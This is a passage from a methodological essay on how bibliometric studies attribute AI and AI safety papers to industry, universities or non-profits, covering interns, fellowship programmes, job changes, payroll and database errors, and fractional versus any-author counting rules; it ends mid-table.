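An intern can reasonably be counted as company staff on a paper written during the internship. The company pays the intern, usually supplies the computers, and often suggests the problem. It may also control what the intern can reveal. UC Davis notes that companies often ask interns to sign an agreement protecting proprietary information, and that this agreement is between the student and the company. The student's university supervisor may then have little say over what the company withholds.

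The case against counting interns as industry authors is that an internship is a small part of a doctorate. The university trained the student and will employ or fund them again in the autumn, when they may well finish the analysis and write most of the paper. Counting interns this way would also distort studies that count people. If a fifth of a department's students each spent one summer at a company and listed it as their affiliation that year, those students would appear to have left for industry and come back.

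How a study should classify a student intern depends on what it counts. A study that counts papers by where the work took place should treat the intern as a company author on the internship paper and as a university author on other papers. If much of the work on the internship paper took place after the student returned to the university, it is reasonable to split the student's credit between the company and the university. A study of how many researchers work in each sector should use the student's main institution throughout.

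### Fellows with a mentor at a company

The affiliations of AI safety fellows are harder to classify, because a fellow may have no conventional employer. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to enter the field, recommends two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. The mentor may work for an AI company, while the fellow may be a student, someone between jobs or an engineer changing careers.

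Take a doctoral student who spends a few months at MATS and writes a paper with a mentor from a company. A study might credit the whole paper to one of three organisations:

- If it credits MATS, the paper belongs to neither universities nor companies, and most studies would label it "other".
- If it credits the mentor's employer, the paper is industry research.
- If it credits the student's university, the paper is academic research.

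Crediting MATS understates the role of the mentor's employer if the mentor chose the question and the company supplied the computing. MATS is the best choice if it provided most of the support, and it has its own research managers who help fellows with their projects. Crediting the mentor's employer overstates its role if the mentor gave an hour of advice a week and the fellow used public models. The university is usually the weakest candidate because it may have done no more than keep the student enrolled, in which case crediting it overstates academia's share.

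A study can avoid assigning the whole paper to one institution by coding each author separately, with the fellow under MATS and the mentor under the company. The paper then counts as industry research under the any-author rule, and the company receives half the credit under fractional counting. But if the mentor appears only in the acknowledgements, any count based on affiliations omits the company. How a study codes these papers can reverse the order of MATS and the company laboratories in rankings of safety publishers.

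Some programmes have rules about which affiliations fellows list. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, requires fellows to list it, at least as a second affiliation, on any paper that comes directly from one of its projects, under its *Authorship Contribution Guidelines*. Neuromatch encourages, but does not require, people in its training programmes to name it, according to its *Publication and Presentation Policy*. The Institute for Advanced Study, in its *Guidelines for Title Page and Acknowledgment Section*, asks visiting members to list the institute if they did most of the work there, and in some cases lets them add a permanent institution. Because these rules differ, two fellows with the same working arrangements can be counted in different sectors.

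Unlike MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program is run by an AI company. At launch, Anthropic said fellows would work full time with its researchers for six months but would not officially be its employees. In a 2025 job posting, Anthropic offered a stipend of $2,100 a week, mentorship, shared workspaces in Berkeley and London, and money for computing. The fellows' formal employer was a "third-party talent partner".

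Anthropic described a later round, with applications due in January 2026, as a four-month programme in which fellows would work on projects that fitted the company's research priorities, mostly using outside infrastructure such as open-source models and public interfaces. It budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing. More than 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. Anthropic does not require a doctorate or previous publications, so some fellows may have no university affiliation to list.

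A study that assigned papers strictly by payroll would have to credit the talent partner, which probably had nothing to do with the research. A count based on printed affiliations would also miss the company if the fellow listed "Independent" or a former university. If the fellow listed the programme's full name, a script that searches for "Anthropic" would probably label him as company staff. A study of company employment should not use that label, because he isn't an employee. A study of company influence should accept it, since it gives a fair idea of who paid for the work and whose priorities shaped it.

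According to Anthropic, over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full time. A fellow who joins before their paper is published may list "Anthropic" as their affiliation, like any other employee, even though they did the work as a fellow.

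## Researchers who change employer before a paper appears

A fellow who joins Anthropic before his paper comes out faces the same choice of affiliation as anyone who changes jobs before finishing a paper. An AI project can easily take more than a year from the first experiment to the conference. If an author moves from a university to a company in that time, how a study labels the paper can depend on the date it uses to look up her employer.

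### One paper and four dates

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher starts a project at a university in January with two colleagues, and they finish the experiments by the end of May. In June she moves to a company, while her colleagues stay. The three post a preprint (a version released before peer review) in September, and a conference publishes the final version the next May. Two years later, when a research team collects data on the paper's authors, she has left the company for an AI safety non-profit.

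| Date of reference | Her employer on that date | Any-author rule | Company's share under fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she did the work (January to May) | University | Not industry | 0 |
| First posting (September) | Company | Industry | One third |
| Formal publication (the next May) | Company | Industry | One third |
| Data collection (two years later) | Non-profit | Not industry | 0 |

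A study of where research takes place should use the date of the work, because the university supported these experiments and the company had no part in them. A study of who controls publication has a better reason to use September, because her new employer may have had to approve the preprint. Using the date of data collection is hard to defend for any purpose, since the non-profit had nothing to do with the paper.

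The paper has the same sector at its first posting in September and its publication in May, but a count by first posting adds it to the company's total a year earlier than a count by publication does. Two studies that agree on every label can therefore find different trends.

All this assumes that she prints her employer on the day. Authors don't always do that.

### What authors print after a move

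When a researcher does the work at a university and joins a company before the paper appears, her primary affiliation is the university under the Frontiers rule that the University of Edinburgh quotes. She can add a present-address note, a footnote that gives her new employer. Some machine learning authors instead list the company under their names and explain in a footnote that they did the work at the university.

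A program that reads only the main list of affiliations will miss the note, just as it misses interns' footnotes, and will label her a university author in one case and a company author in the other.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a paper by OpenAI's alignment team, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human ratings to train a language model to do what users ask. The paper lists all 20 authors under OpenAI, but a footnote says that Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano did the work while at OpenAI. It gives their current affiliations as Anthropic for Askell and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, for Christiano.

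Coding by the main list gives OpenAI all the credit. Under fractional counting, coding by the current affiliations in the footnote gives OpenAI 90%, and Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center 5% each. The paper then no longer counts as company-only, because one author now belongs to a non-profit. The main list is the better choice for most purposes, since the authors state that the two who moved did the work at OpenAI.

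Affiliations can also change between versions of a preprint. The postdoc might list the university in the September version and the company in a December revision. A study that collects first versions would label her as a university author, while one that collects the latest versions would label her as a company author. Comparing the versions would suggest that she moved between September and December, although she moved in June. The comparison also wouldn't show whether she had left the university or added a second post.

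### Applying a current profile to older papers

Looking up authors' current profiles is easier than reading old title pages, but it gives the wrong affiliation for people who have since changed employer. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind a 2022 paper, went to Anthropic in 2024. A study that used his profile after the move would wrongly credit Anthropic with part of that paper.

These errors probably don't cancel out, because industry's share of AI researchers has been growing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) used US payroll records to follow 42,000 AI researchers. By the early 2020s, about 3.4% of those at universities were leaving for other employers each year. If that rate held for five years and nobody returned, about 16 of every 100 academics would have left, and a study that applied current profiles to five-year-old papers would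 mislabel all of them.

The real number would be somewhat lower, because about 30% of leavers did not stay in industry over five years. But for researchers under 40, who were leaving at 6.6% a year, the same calculation gives 29 in 100.

The error is also likely to be larger for successful papers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared first-time submitters to ICLR, a leading AI conference, whose papers were accepted with similar first-time submitters whose papers had similar ratings but were not accepted. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that.

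A successful paper can lead a company to hire its author. A study that labels papers by authors' later jobs will then count some university papers as company papers partly because they did well, making company research look more successful than it is. A dated career history, such as the one NeurIPS requires on OpenReview, avoids this problem if the author has kept it accurate.

### Career histories built from papers

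Studying researchers' moves requires a record of each person's employer over time. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, built career histories from the affiliations on 786,118 AI papers. They gave each researcher one affiliation a year, the one on most of the researcher's papers that year. They found that 4,751 of 60,701 researchers, a little under 8%, switched sectors.

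This method can date a move too late. Suppose three of the postdoc's papers come out in the autumn after she joins the company, and two of them list her old university. Her career history will show her at the university until the next year. If she never publishes after joining the company, the history will not show the move.

Authorship counts miss people who stop publishing, which is a serious gap because researchers publish much less after they leave universities. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities and stayed away for at least four years with people who moved between academic jobs. Relative to the second group, the leavers' paper output was down by about 25% in the year of the move, 49% a year later, 59% after two years and 65% after three.

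The decline may be gradual because papers begun at the university continued to appear after their authors had left. It could also be because people who join companies move into product work over time, or because their employers let them publish less.

The leavers' chance of publishing anything in a given year also fell by 30 percentage points. Akcigit and colleagues call this a reduction of one third, but it would be nearly half from the 65% starting level in their appendix.

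Jurowetzki, Hain and two other researchers returned to the subject in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), using OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and their later research tended to be less novel and have less impact. The finding about later research applies only to people who kept publishing, because the database does not capture novel work done inside a company and never released.

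### Payroll records

Akcigit and colleagues used employment data from the US Census Bureau, so they could follow people who stopped publishing. They took authors' names and affiliations from Microsoft Academic Graph and looked for people with matching names who lived within 50 miles of the institution listed on the paper. They also matched the institution to an employer in the Census Bureau's business register. They then searched payroll records for evidence that the person had worked for that employer within two years before or after publication. They found a match for 63% of paper-author pairs.

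The two-year window helps match people who change jobs. The researchers could match the postdoc whether she listed the university or the company on the paper, because she worked for both within two years of the conference. After matching her, they can follow her earnings every quarter for as long as she has a job that the records cover.

In 2001, 48% of AI researchers in these data worked in industry, and by 2019 the share was 68%. "Industry" here means any main job outside universities, business schools and computer training. That includes hospitals, and would include the safety non-profit in the example, so technology companies' share in 2019 must have been below 68%.

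The definition of a researcher is also broad. It covers anyone who has published most often in AI or a closely related field, starting from their first paper. Someone who published twice as a student and now does no research still counts. The number of AI researchers at universities still grew, from about 3,800 in the first period of the data to 12,000 in the last, while the number elsewhere grew from 3,500 to 22,500.

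Industry's share of AI papers grew from 27% to 32%, much less than its share of people did. If both pairs of figures cover the same years, a researcher in industry published about 40% as many papers as one at a university at the start, and about 22% as many at the end. If the ratio had stayed at 40%, industry's share of papers would have reached about 46%.

A summary of the study from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago includes the 68% but not the 32%, although the 32% is the relevant figure for claims about published research. Akcigit and colleagues do not explain how they assign papers with authors in both sectors, so the 32% is not directly comparable with the 38% that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found under the any-author rule.

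Payroll records have gaps of their own:

| Situation | Printed affiliations | US payroll records |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher joins a company and stops publishing | Miss the move | Show the move |
| A professor consults for a company as a contractor | Show the company if she lists it | Usually miss the company |
| A professor has a salaried part-time post at a company | Show the company if she lists it | Show both jobs |
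| A doctoral student lives on a stipend | Show the university if the student lists it | Sometimes miss the student |
| A researcher takes a job outside the United States | Show the new employer if she publishes and lists it | Miss the new job |

The yearly payroll data also usually omit summer internships, because Akcigit and colleagues required pay from the same employer in three consecutive quarters. That requirement suits a study of where people mainly work, but it means the data can't identify papers that came from internships.

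The biggest limitation of payroll records for classifying papers is that they don't show what anyone worked on. They could confirm that the postdoc changed employers in the second quarter, but not that the experiments were finished by then.

Job histories that researchers post online fill some of the gaps. Miserocchi and colleagues matched about 150,000 computer science authors to profiles on a professional networking site, which include jobs outside the United States and can include jobs in which the person never publishes. Among people with doctorates, the share working in industry three years after graduating rose from 39% for 2005 graduates to 53% for 2020 graduates. The profiles are only as accurate and complete as people make them, and the data exclude authors without a matching profile.

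Their results on publishing are close to those from the payroll data. Five years after moving to one of the six big firms, researchers published about 57% less than people who had moved into tenure-track jobs. Because the two studies used different employment records, a flaw in one of them is unlikely to explain the drop. But some of it may be a return to normal, since the publication rates of researchers who joined the big firms had been rising quickly before they moved. Miserocchi and colleagues point out that people may publish more when they expect a company to recruit them.

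### How heavy hiring changes a count

Researchers who were productive just before changing employers have many papers still to come out. When companies hire many researchers at once, the affiliations on those papers can make a count of industry research change earlier or later than industry research itself does.

Suppose 100 university researchers each write one single-author paper a year, which appears the following year. At the start of year 2, a company hires 20 of them. From then on, those 20 write 65% fewer papers, a total of 7 a year.

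| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers at the company | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Company's share of papers if the 20 print their current employer | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| Company's share of papers if the 20 print where they did the work | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Every paper that appears in year 2 came from work at the university. If the 20 researchers who moved list their current employer, a fifth of the papers are counted as the company's a year before any of its own research is published. The company's share then falls to 8%, although nobody has left it. If they list the place where they did the work, every affiliation is correct, but the count doesn't change for a year after a fifth of the researchers have left the university.

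With 3.4% of academics leaving each year and a one-year delay between research and publication, roughly 3 in 100 papers by academics would list the wrong affiliation if everyone wrote alone and gave their employer at publication. The annual rate was previously about 2.2%, so the increase would add only about one percentage point to industry's apparent growth.

The effect on real counts could be several times larger. Under the any-author rule, one author who moves can turn a six-author university paper into an industry paper. Researchers who move to big firms also tend to have more forthcoming papers than usual.

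### When a part-time post looks like a move

A professor with two jobs can also appear to leave a university and come back when neither job has changed. Suppose she holds a half-time post at a company for three years and publishes five papers a year, listing one employer on each. She lists the company on two papers in the first year, three in the second and two in the third. A career history based on each year's most common affiliation would show her moving from the university to the company and back.

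Payroll data can produce the same result for a different reason. Akcigit and colleagues classified people by their highest-paid job. If the professor earns $40,000 a quarter from the university and $50,000 from a part-time company post, they would count her as working in industry. When the post ends, she would seem to return to academia, although she may have taught throughout.

The opposite mistake is possible too, since some of the short dual affiliations that Yue found in Scopus may really have been moves.

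Jurowetzki and colleagues counted moves in both directions but did not separately identify people who returned to their original sector. To address this in their estimates of publishing, Akcigit and colleagues required four years in academia before the move and four years outside it afterwards. This rule excludes most short posts, but it would still include a professor who kept her university job while earning more from a company than from her university for four years.

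Salaried second jobs are common enough to affect counts of industry authorship. Among AI researchers whose main job was at a university, 9.9% had another job outside academia in 2001–2016, and 11.5% did in 2017–2021. The data exclude contractors' pay, so these figures understate outside work overall. They also include any employer outside academia, so they overstate how many of these researchers held jobs at AI companies.

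It is unclear whether these arrangements have kept spreading since then. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some professors see no change in how often companies and universities agree to share a researcher, while others believe competition for talent has made this rarer. If it is rarer, a researcher whose affiliation changes from a university to a company is more likely to have actually left the university now than in 2018.

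## How databases record, classify and lose affiliations

Most studies of industry authorship cover too many papers for anyone to read the title pages, so they extract affiliations with software or use a database that was built this way. Either method can mislabel a paper even when every author has listed the right employer.

### From the printed line to a label

Suppose the professor on the invented paper teaches at Toronto and spends her company day at Google DeepMind. She lists her affiliation as "Department of Computer Science, University of Toronto, and Google DeepMind, Toronto, Canada". Her student lists only the university and states in a footnote that he did the work as a Google DeepMind intern.

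A PDF stores characters and their positions on the page but doesn't mark which ones form an affiliation, so software has to infer this from the layout. Many researchers use GROBID, a free program that converts papers into structured text with separate fields for titles, authors and affiliations. Kazuhiro Yamauchi and Marie Katsurai ran it on 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences, for *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*. They describe it as the best tool of its kind, but its output had omissions and errors. One "affiliation" in their data consisted of a department, a university and a full street address.

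The student's footnote is likely to be lost at this step. The professor's two affiliations may be merged into one string, or the program may attach one of them to the wrong author. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, used GROBID on about 65,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP) and had to discard 3,687 of them because affiliations were missing or garbled.

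The next step is to match each string to a known organisation, since authors write the same name in many ways. Yamauchi and Katsurai used S2AFF, a program that picks out the institution's name and looks for it in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research organisations. They accepted matches that scored above 0.9, which linked 22,408 of the 25,581 distinct strings to just 2,648 organisations.

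S2AFF returns the best match for each string. If GROBID has left the professor's two affiliations in one string, S2AFF drops either Toronto or Google DeepMind, and its output doesn't show that there were two.

The register also gives each organisation a type, such as education, company, nonprofit or government. Yamauchi and Katsurai count only organisations of the type "company" as industry. A company too new or too small to be in the register has no type, so somebody has to label it another way.

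Even when a database records a second affiliation, researchers can drop it when they build their dataset. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities and kept one affiliation per author. It chose one of these eleven institutions if the author listed any, and otherwise used the first affiliation on the paper. The professor would count entirely as Google DeepMind, because Toronto isn't one of the six universities. Berkeley is, so if she taught there, the published rule wouldn't determine which affiliation to keep.

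### Names the software does not recognise

The methods differ most in how they treat a name that is not on their lists.

Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR) for 16 academic terms and the names of 34 organisations that they classed as industry. The word "University" covers most of the world's universities, but a company counts only if its own name is on the list. The list omits Baidu, Samsung and OpenAI, so a paper by OpenAI and a university would count as purely academic, and a paper by OpenAI alone would get no label, like about 10% of the papers in the study. Hagendorff and Meding took terms only from earlier analyses of the conferences, which left these gaps but was a fair way to avoid accusations of choosing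 names to suit a result.

Their search also risked finding companies that weren't there, because it ignored capitalization and matched parts of words. They put spaces around "MIT", "NEC" and "Intel" so that, for example, "MIT" would not match "admit". They don't mention doing this for the other names. If they didn't, "Uber" would match the surname of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known academic in the field.

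False matches may have become more common during the period Hagendorff and Meding studied. In 2017 ICML began printing affiliations at the bottom of the first column, below the start of the text. From then on, their program searched up to the first 5,000 characters of each ICML paper, which would normally include the abstract. A university paper with "Netflix" in its abstract could therefore count as mixed in 2017 but academic in 2016. Hagendorff and Meding expected few such errors, and they may be right, but these errors would all push the trend toward more mixed papers.

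They found that the share of mixed papers grew by about 3.6 percentage points a year from 2015 to 2019, while the purely academic share fell by 2.9 points and the company-only share barely changed. Their counts imply that about 29% of all the papers named an organisation on the industry list. They also found a company's name in the acknowledgements of roughly 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers, which means that many company ties appear in the acknowledgements but not in the affiliations.

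Hagendorff and Meding say plainly that they can't detect a company affiliation that an author leaves off the paper.

Bosten and Kleinberg looked for patterns as well as names. Abbreviations such as "ltd" and "GmbH" and brand names such as Meta and OpenAI marked an affiliation as industry. They revised the patterns repeatedly until these covered 99.62% of affiliations. This figure measures coverage, not accuracy, and includes affiliations they labelled "unsure", which they counted as non-industry, and "other", which they ignored.

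Of the 58,687 NLP papers kept for analysis, 27.65% had at least one industry author and 2.68% had only industry authors. The 3,687 papers discarded for missing or garbled affiliations create more uncertainty than the 0.38% of affiliations that were unmatched. The overall share with an industry author would be 26% if none of the discarded papers had one and 32% if all of them did.

Yamauchi and Katsurai compared three methods for classifying names that the register could not match. One looked for the name on an existing list and then for academic keywords, another checked whether the top web results had academic or government addresses, and the third was a statistical classifier trained on names from the register. The keyword method labelled a name as a company unless it was listed as academic or contained a term such as "Universi" or "Department". An unfamiliar non-profit would therefore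 be classified as industry, whereas Hagendorff and Meding's search would have ignored it.

The three methods agreed on 3,970 names, and four people spent about 35 hours classifying the other 1,842 by hand. The total of 5,812 is more than the number of names the register failed to match, so the comparison probably included matched names too. Classifying names by hand was slow, but it was used where the automatic methods were least reliable.

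Yamauchi and Katsurai found that 1,919 papers, or 9.3%, were mixed. The share was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until about 2020 or 2021, and then fell. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, about 25% of papers had both industry and non-industry authors. The two studies cover different conferences, years and companies. Among companies, Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba dominate at AAAI and IJCAI, where Google has only 57 mixed papers in 14 years. Software may also explain some of the gap, but measuring how much would require running both methods on the same papers.

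Liang and colleagues used the same register, along with a list of academic words that included "academy". Alibaba, one of the largest companies in the field, calls its research arm DAMO Academy, so a word list like this could misclassify the company as a university if it was missing from the register.

Liang and colleagues took authors' affiliations from Microsoft Academic Graph, which Ahmed and Wahed had passed over in favour of Scopus. The copy that Liang and colleagues used, from late 2021, included authors with both academic and industry affiliations, so it kept at least some second affiliations, though it may have lost others.

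Liang and colleagues found that company-only papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than purely academic ones to be among the most cited 10% five years later. Academic papers drew on more unusual combinations of sources. Papers with both company and university authors resembled company papers when the first and last authors were from companies, and academic papers when they were from universities. Random labelling errors would make the groups look more alike than they are. But the errors may not be random if the companies missing from a register tend to be new ones whose papers attract unusual attention.

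### Organisations of unclear sector

Some organisations are hard to label even for a person with plenty of time. Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto are AI institutes that have close ties to universities and also work with companies. Hagendorff and Meding classified Mila as academic and Vector as industry. They also classified Data61 as industry, although it is part of Australia's national science agency.

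The choice affects their main result. A paper by a Toronto professor who lists both her university and the Vector Institute counts as mixed, even if she has no coauthors and no company is involved. Vector opened in 2017, in the middle of the period they studied, so some of the growth in mixed papers must come from professors who joined it, though the published figures don't show how much.

Institutes named after companies can also be misclassified. The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago is a graduate school for computer science that grew out of a Japanese university founded by Toyota. A search for "Toyota" labels it as industry. Yamauchi and Katsurai's keywords would too, since its name contains none of their academic terms, but its ".edu" web address would mark it as academic. If the register had missed it, their methods would have given conflicting results and a person would have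 looked it up.

A joint laboratory is a single affiliation that belongs to both sectors. Hagendorff and Meding's search matches the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab to "IBM" but not to "MIT", because the spaces they added to avoid matching "admit" also exclude "MIT-IBM". An author who lists only this laboratory would therefore look like an IBM employee.

Non-profits matter more in AI safety than in most of the field, and the studies disagree about whether to count them as industry. Bosten and Kleinberg count them as non-industry. Yamauchi and Katsurai treat them as academic, so a paper by a non-profit and a company is labelled an "industry–academia collaboration" even though it involves no university. The payroll study by Akcigit and colleagues classified similar employers as industry.

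In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Shama Maganur and Mayank Kejriwal used a language model to label each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown, with no separate category for non-profits. If the model couldn't label a paper from the affiliation text, it used the authors' e-mail addresses. It was instructed to treat ".ai" as a commercial ending and some ".org" addresses as ambiguous. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety are safety non-profits with web addresses that end in ".ai", so their papers could be labelled as industry when the model relied on e-mail addresses. A paper from a safety group with an ".org" address might be labelled as unknown.

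OpenAI has changed category over time. It started in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In 2025 that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, under the non-profit's control. Bosten and Kleinberg's brand-name pattern classifies OpenAI as industry in every year, including those when it was only a non-profit. A label from a current register has the same fault, because it applies an organisation's present type to all its past work.

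A study of commercial incentives should probably count OpenAI as a non-profit until 2019 and as a company afterwards. The non-profit's formal control over the subsidiary is a weak reason to keep counting OpenAI as a non-profit, since the subsidiary had investors and sold products. A study of who had large computing budgets might reasonably group OpenAI with the companies from the start. Either choice is defensible if the study states it.

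### Companies and papers missing from the data

Even a correctly labelled company is undercounted if the database doesn't link it to its papers. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open database of publications, to study generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, and found that it contained no papers from Anthropic. They collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, because OpenAlex omits papers that companies publish only on their own sites. They did not do this for Meta, and warn that their figures probably understate company research as a result.

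Since OpenAlex includes most arXiv preprints, some of Anthropic's papers were probably in the database without a link to the company. OpenAlex also revises its records, including those for older papers, so a later copy may link them correctly. Anyone who uses it to count safety papers should first search for Anthropic by name and give the date of the copy they used.

Lists of companies can also have gaps. For their automatic count of NLP papers, Abdalla and colleagues used a list of the 100 largest publicly traded technology companies. Such a list leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded. Although market value is a reasonable guide to how powerful a company is, it is a poor guide to whether the company publishes safety research.

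These omissions barely affect a count of all AI papers. Even in generative AI, Strauss and colleagues count only 62 Anthropic papers after dividing credit among authors, a little over 1% of the total for the eleven institutions they studied. But safety research is a much smaller field, where a few companies do much of the work. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety papers had far more citations than those of any university they tracked.

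Suppose a set of 100 safety papers contains 60 by universities alone, 20 by Anthropic alone, 10 by Anthropic with a university, and 10 by other companies. Industry's share under the any-author rule is 40%. If the database does not recognise Anthropic, the 10 joint papers are counted as university papers. The 20 papers by Anthropic alone have no known institution, and many studies would drop them from the total. In those studies, industry's share falls to 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

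Databases that concentrate on formally published work may lose company papers in another way. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 AI papers with public code. He took affiliations from OpenAlex, filled gaps with e-mail addresses and affiliations that GROBID extracted from the PDFs, and classified unfamiliar names by hand. About 79.5% of the papers were academic, 15.5% mixed and 5.1% company-only. ("Academic" here includes non-profits and government bodies.)

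Most of the papers began as preprints. Houssard found that 23.2% of the academic papers had later appeared in full publication, compared with 14.3% of the mixed papers and 4.7% of the company-only papers. If these rates held for the whole sample, removing the unpublished preprints would cut the share of papers with a company author from about 21% to about 12%.

Houssard concludes that company researchers are more selective about where they publish. That may be true, but 23.2% is low even for academics in a field where many preprints are later published at conferences, so his data may have missed some conference versions. If so, and if companies prefer conferences to journals, the missing versions would explain part of the difference between the groups.

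### All AI articles and leading conferences

The company share looks much smaller in a database of all AI research than at the leading conferences. In *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, Poleg charts the share in OpenAlex from 1990 to 2025, using the any-author rule and OpenAlex's own company labels. Poleg writes that company researchers still take part in "only a small minority" of indexed AI papers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found company co-authors on 38% of papers at leading conferences in 2020.

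Both descriptions can be right, because the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published less than a twentieth of the field's papers in 2024. If 38% of those conference papers had a company author, they would add less than two percentage points to the company share of all publications. If the remaining publications had the same company share as the Brazilian conference BRACIS, 7.2%, the overall share would be about 9%.

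Bosten and Kleinberg show the same effect within a single field, using a constant method. Industry authors appeared on 35% of papers at EMNLP and 32% at ACL, the two most prominent NLP conferences in their data, but on 18% of workshop papers. Including more workshops in a count would therefore lower the industry share even if the same people were doing the research.

Missing affiliations affect the OpenAlex figure too. Poleg's denominator excludes AI articles with no recognised institution, which is sensible if those articles resemble the rest. If they come disproportionately from new companies, the chart understates industry's share, though probably not by enough to turn a small minority into a large one.

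The broad count is the right measure of what proportion of the world's AI articles involve companies. But it gives a paper in a minor journal the same weight as one at NeurIPS, so it is a poor guide to who produces the work other researchers read and build on.

### The trend in preprints since 2021

Maganur and Kejriwal collected about 127,000 preprints from 2021 to 2025 in arXiv's artificial intelligence category. They took affiliations from OpenAlex, or from the web version of the paper if OpenAlex had no record of it, and a language model assigned the labels. On a test set of 100 papers, the model was right 87% of the time when given only affiliations and 93% when also given e-mail addresses.

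Even so, between 28% and 37% of the papers each year ended up as "unknown". To estimate what these were, Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 unknown papers from each year by hand and reassigned the rest in the same proportions. Their counts allow three versions of industry's share of papers under the any-author rule:

| Year | Unknown papers | Share if unknown papers count as non-industry | Share without the unknown papers | Share after reassignment |
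|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32% | 26.0% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| 2022 | 30% | 27.1% | 38.7% | 35.5% |
| 2023 | 28% | 26.7% | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| 2024 | 29% | 25.1% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| 2025 | 37% | 22.4% | 35.4% | 36.3% |

Between 2021 and 2025, industry's share fell by almost four percentage points, fell by three, or rose by less than one, depending on how the unknown papers are treated. The first estimate is the least believable, because 19 of the 50 unknown papers inspected for 2025 had a company affiliation. The third, which reassigns the unknown papers based on samples, is the best, but the samples contain only 50 papers each. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 32% to 40% for 2021 and 32% to 41% for 2025. The data are therefore consistent with no change in industry's share, while the number of papers more than tripled.

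The small samples also explain why company-only papers seemed to rise by 105% from 2023 to 2024, when the rise before reassignment was 56%. Of the 50 unknown papers inspected for each year, 3 were company-only in 2023 and 7 in 2024.

In December 2025, only 12 of more than 3,000 papers were labelled as mixed, which Maganur and Kejriwal attribute to incomplete data. If affiliations reach a database more slowly than papers do, the latest months of any such series will show a fall in company involvement that may disappear as the database is updated.

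Their main conclusion is that universities and companies collaborate far less than they would by chance. They calculate how many papers would be mixed if authors came together at random:

expected mixed share for papers with k authors = 1 − a^k − c^k

Here a is the proportion of authors who are academic and c is the proportion from companies, so a + c = 1. In their counts, c is roughly 28%, so the expected share of mixed papers among those with five authors is about 80%. In most months the real share was between 15% and 25%. The ratio of the real share to the expected share was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after reassignment.

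A ratio below one is weak evidence of a divide between the sectors. Researchers write mostly with colleagues from their own institution, so two neighbouring universities would probably also have a low ratio. The evidence is weaker still because Maganur and Kejriwal had one label per paper and none for individual authors, so they assumed that half of each mixed paper's authors came from companies. If the true proportion is lower, because many mixed papers have one intern or part-time professor as their only link to a company, then c is too high, and so is the number of mixed papers they expected.

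## Rules for counting papers with both kinds of author

Even if a database has every affiliation right, a researcher still has to decide how much of a mixed paper to credit to companies. The common rules produce very different counts for the same set of papers, and interns and part-time professors affect the count much more under some rules than others.

### The rules as formulas

Give each author a number c, the part of that author that a study assigns to companies. It is 0 for a university author and 1 for a company author. If the study splits an author equally among several affiliations, c is the number of companies divided by the number of affiliations, so a professor who lists one university and one company has a c of one half. The average over a paper's n authors is its company fraction, the measure that Yue used:

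f = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Each rule gives every paper a value between 0 and 1, and the industry share of papers is the mean of these values.

| Rule | Value of one paper |
|---|---|
| Any-author | 1 if f is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| Company-only | 1 if f equals 1, otherwise 0 |
| Majority | 1 if f is above ½, otherwise 0 |
| Fractional, equal shares per author | f |
| Fractional, equal shares per organisation | companies on the paper / all organisations on the paper |
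| Lead attribution | c of the author judged to have led the work |

The any-author rule measures how often companies take part in research, while fractional counting is meant to measure how much they contribute. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) mentions the same distinction in studies of countries and universities. Fractional counting only measures contribution well if the authors did roughly equal amounts of work, which no one can tell from a list of names.

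Lead attribution avoids that assumption but needs a way to identify the leader. Most studies use the first author. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, point out that this makes no sense in fields that list authors alphabetically. It also has a weakness in AI, where the first author may well be an intern. Yamauchi and Katsurai, in *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, used first authorship in their 1,919 mixed papers to conclude that universities lead most collaborations. If some of those first authors were interns who listed only their universities, companies led more of the work than first authorship indicates.

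### One paper with four authors

Suppose a paper has four authors:

- an intern who did the work at a company but lists only his university
- a professor who lists both the university and the company
- a full-time employee of the company
- a student at the university

The employee and the student are easy to code. The company's share of the paper depends on the other two.

| How the study codes the intern and the professor | Intern | Professor | Employee | Student | Company fraction |
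|---|---|---|---|---|---|
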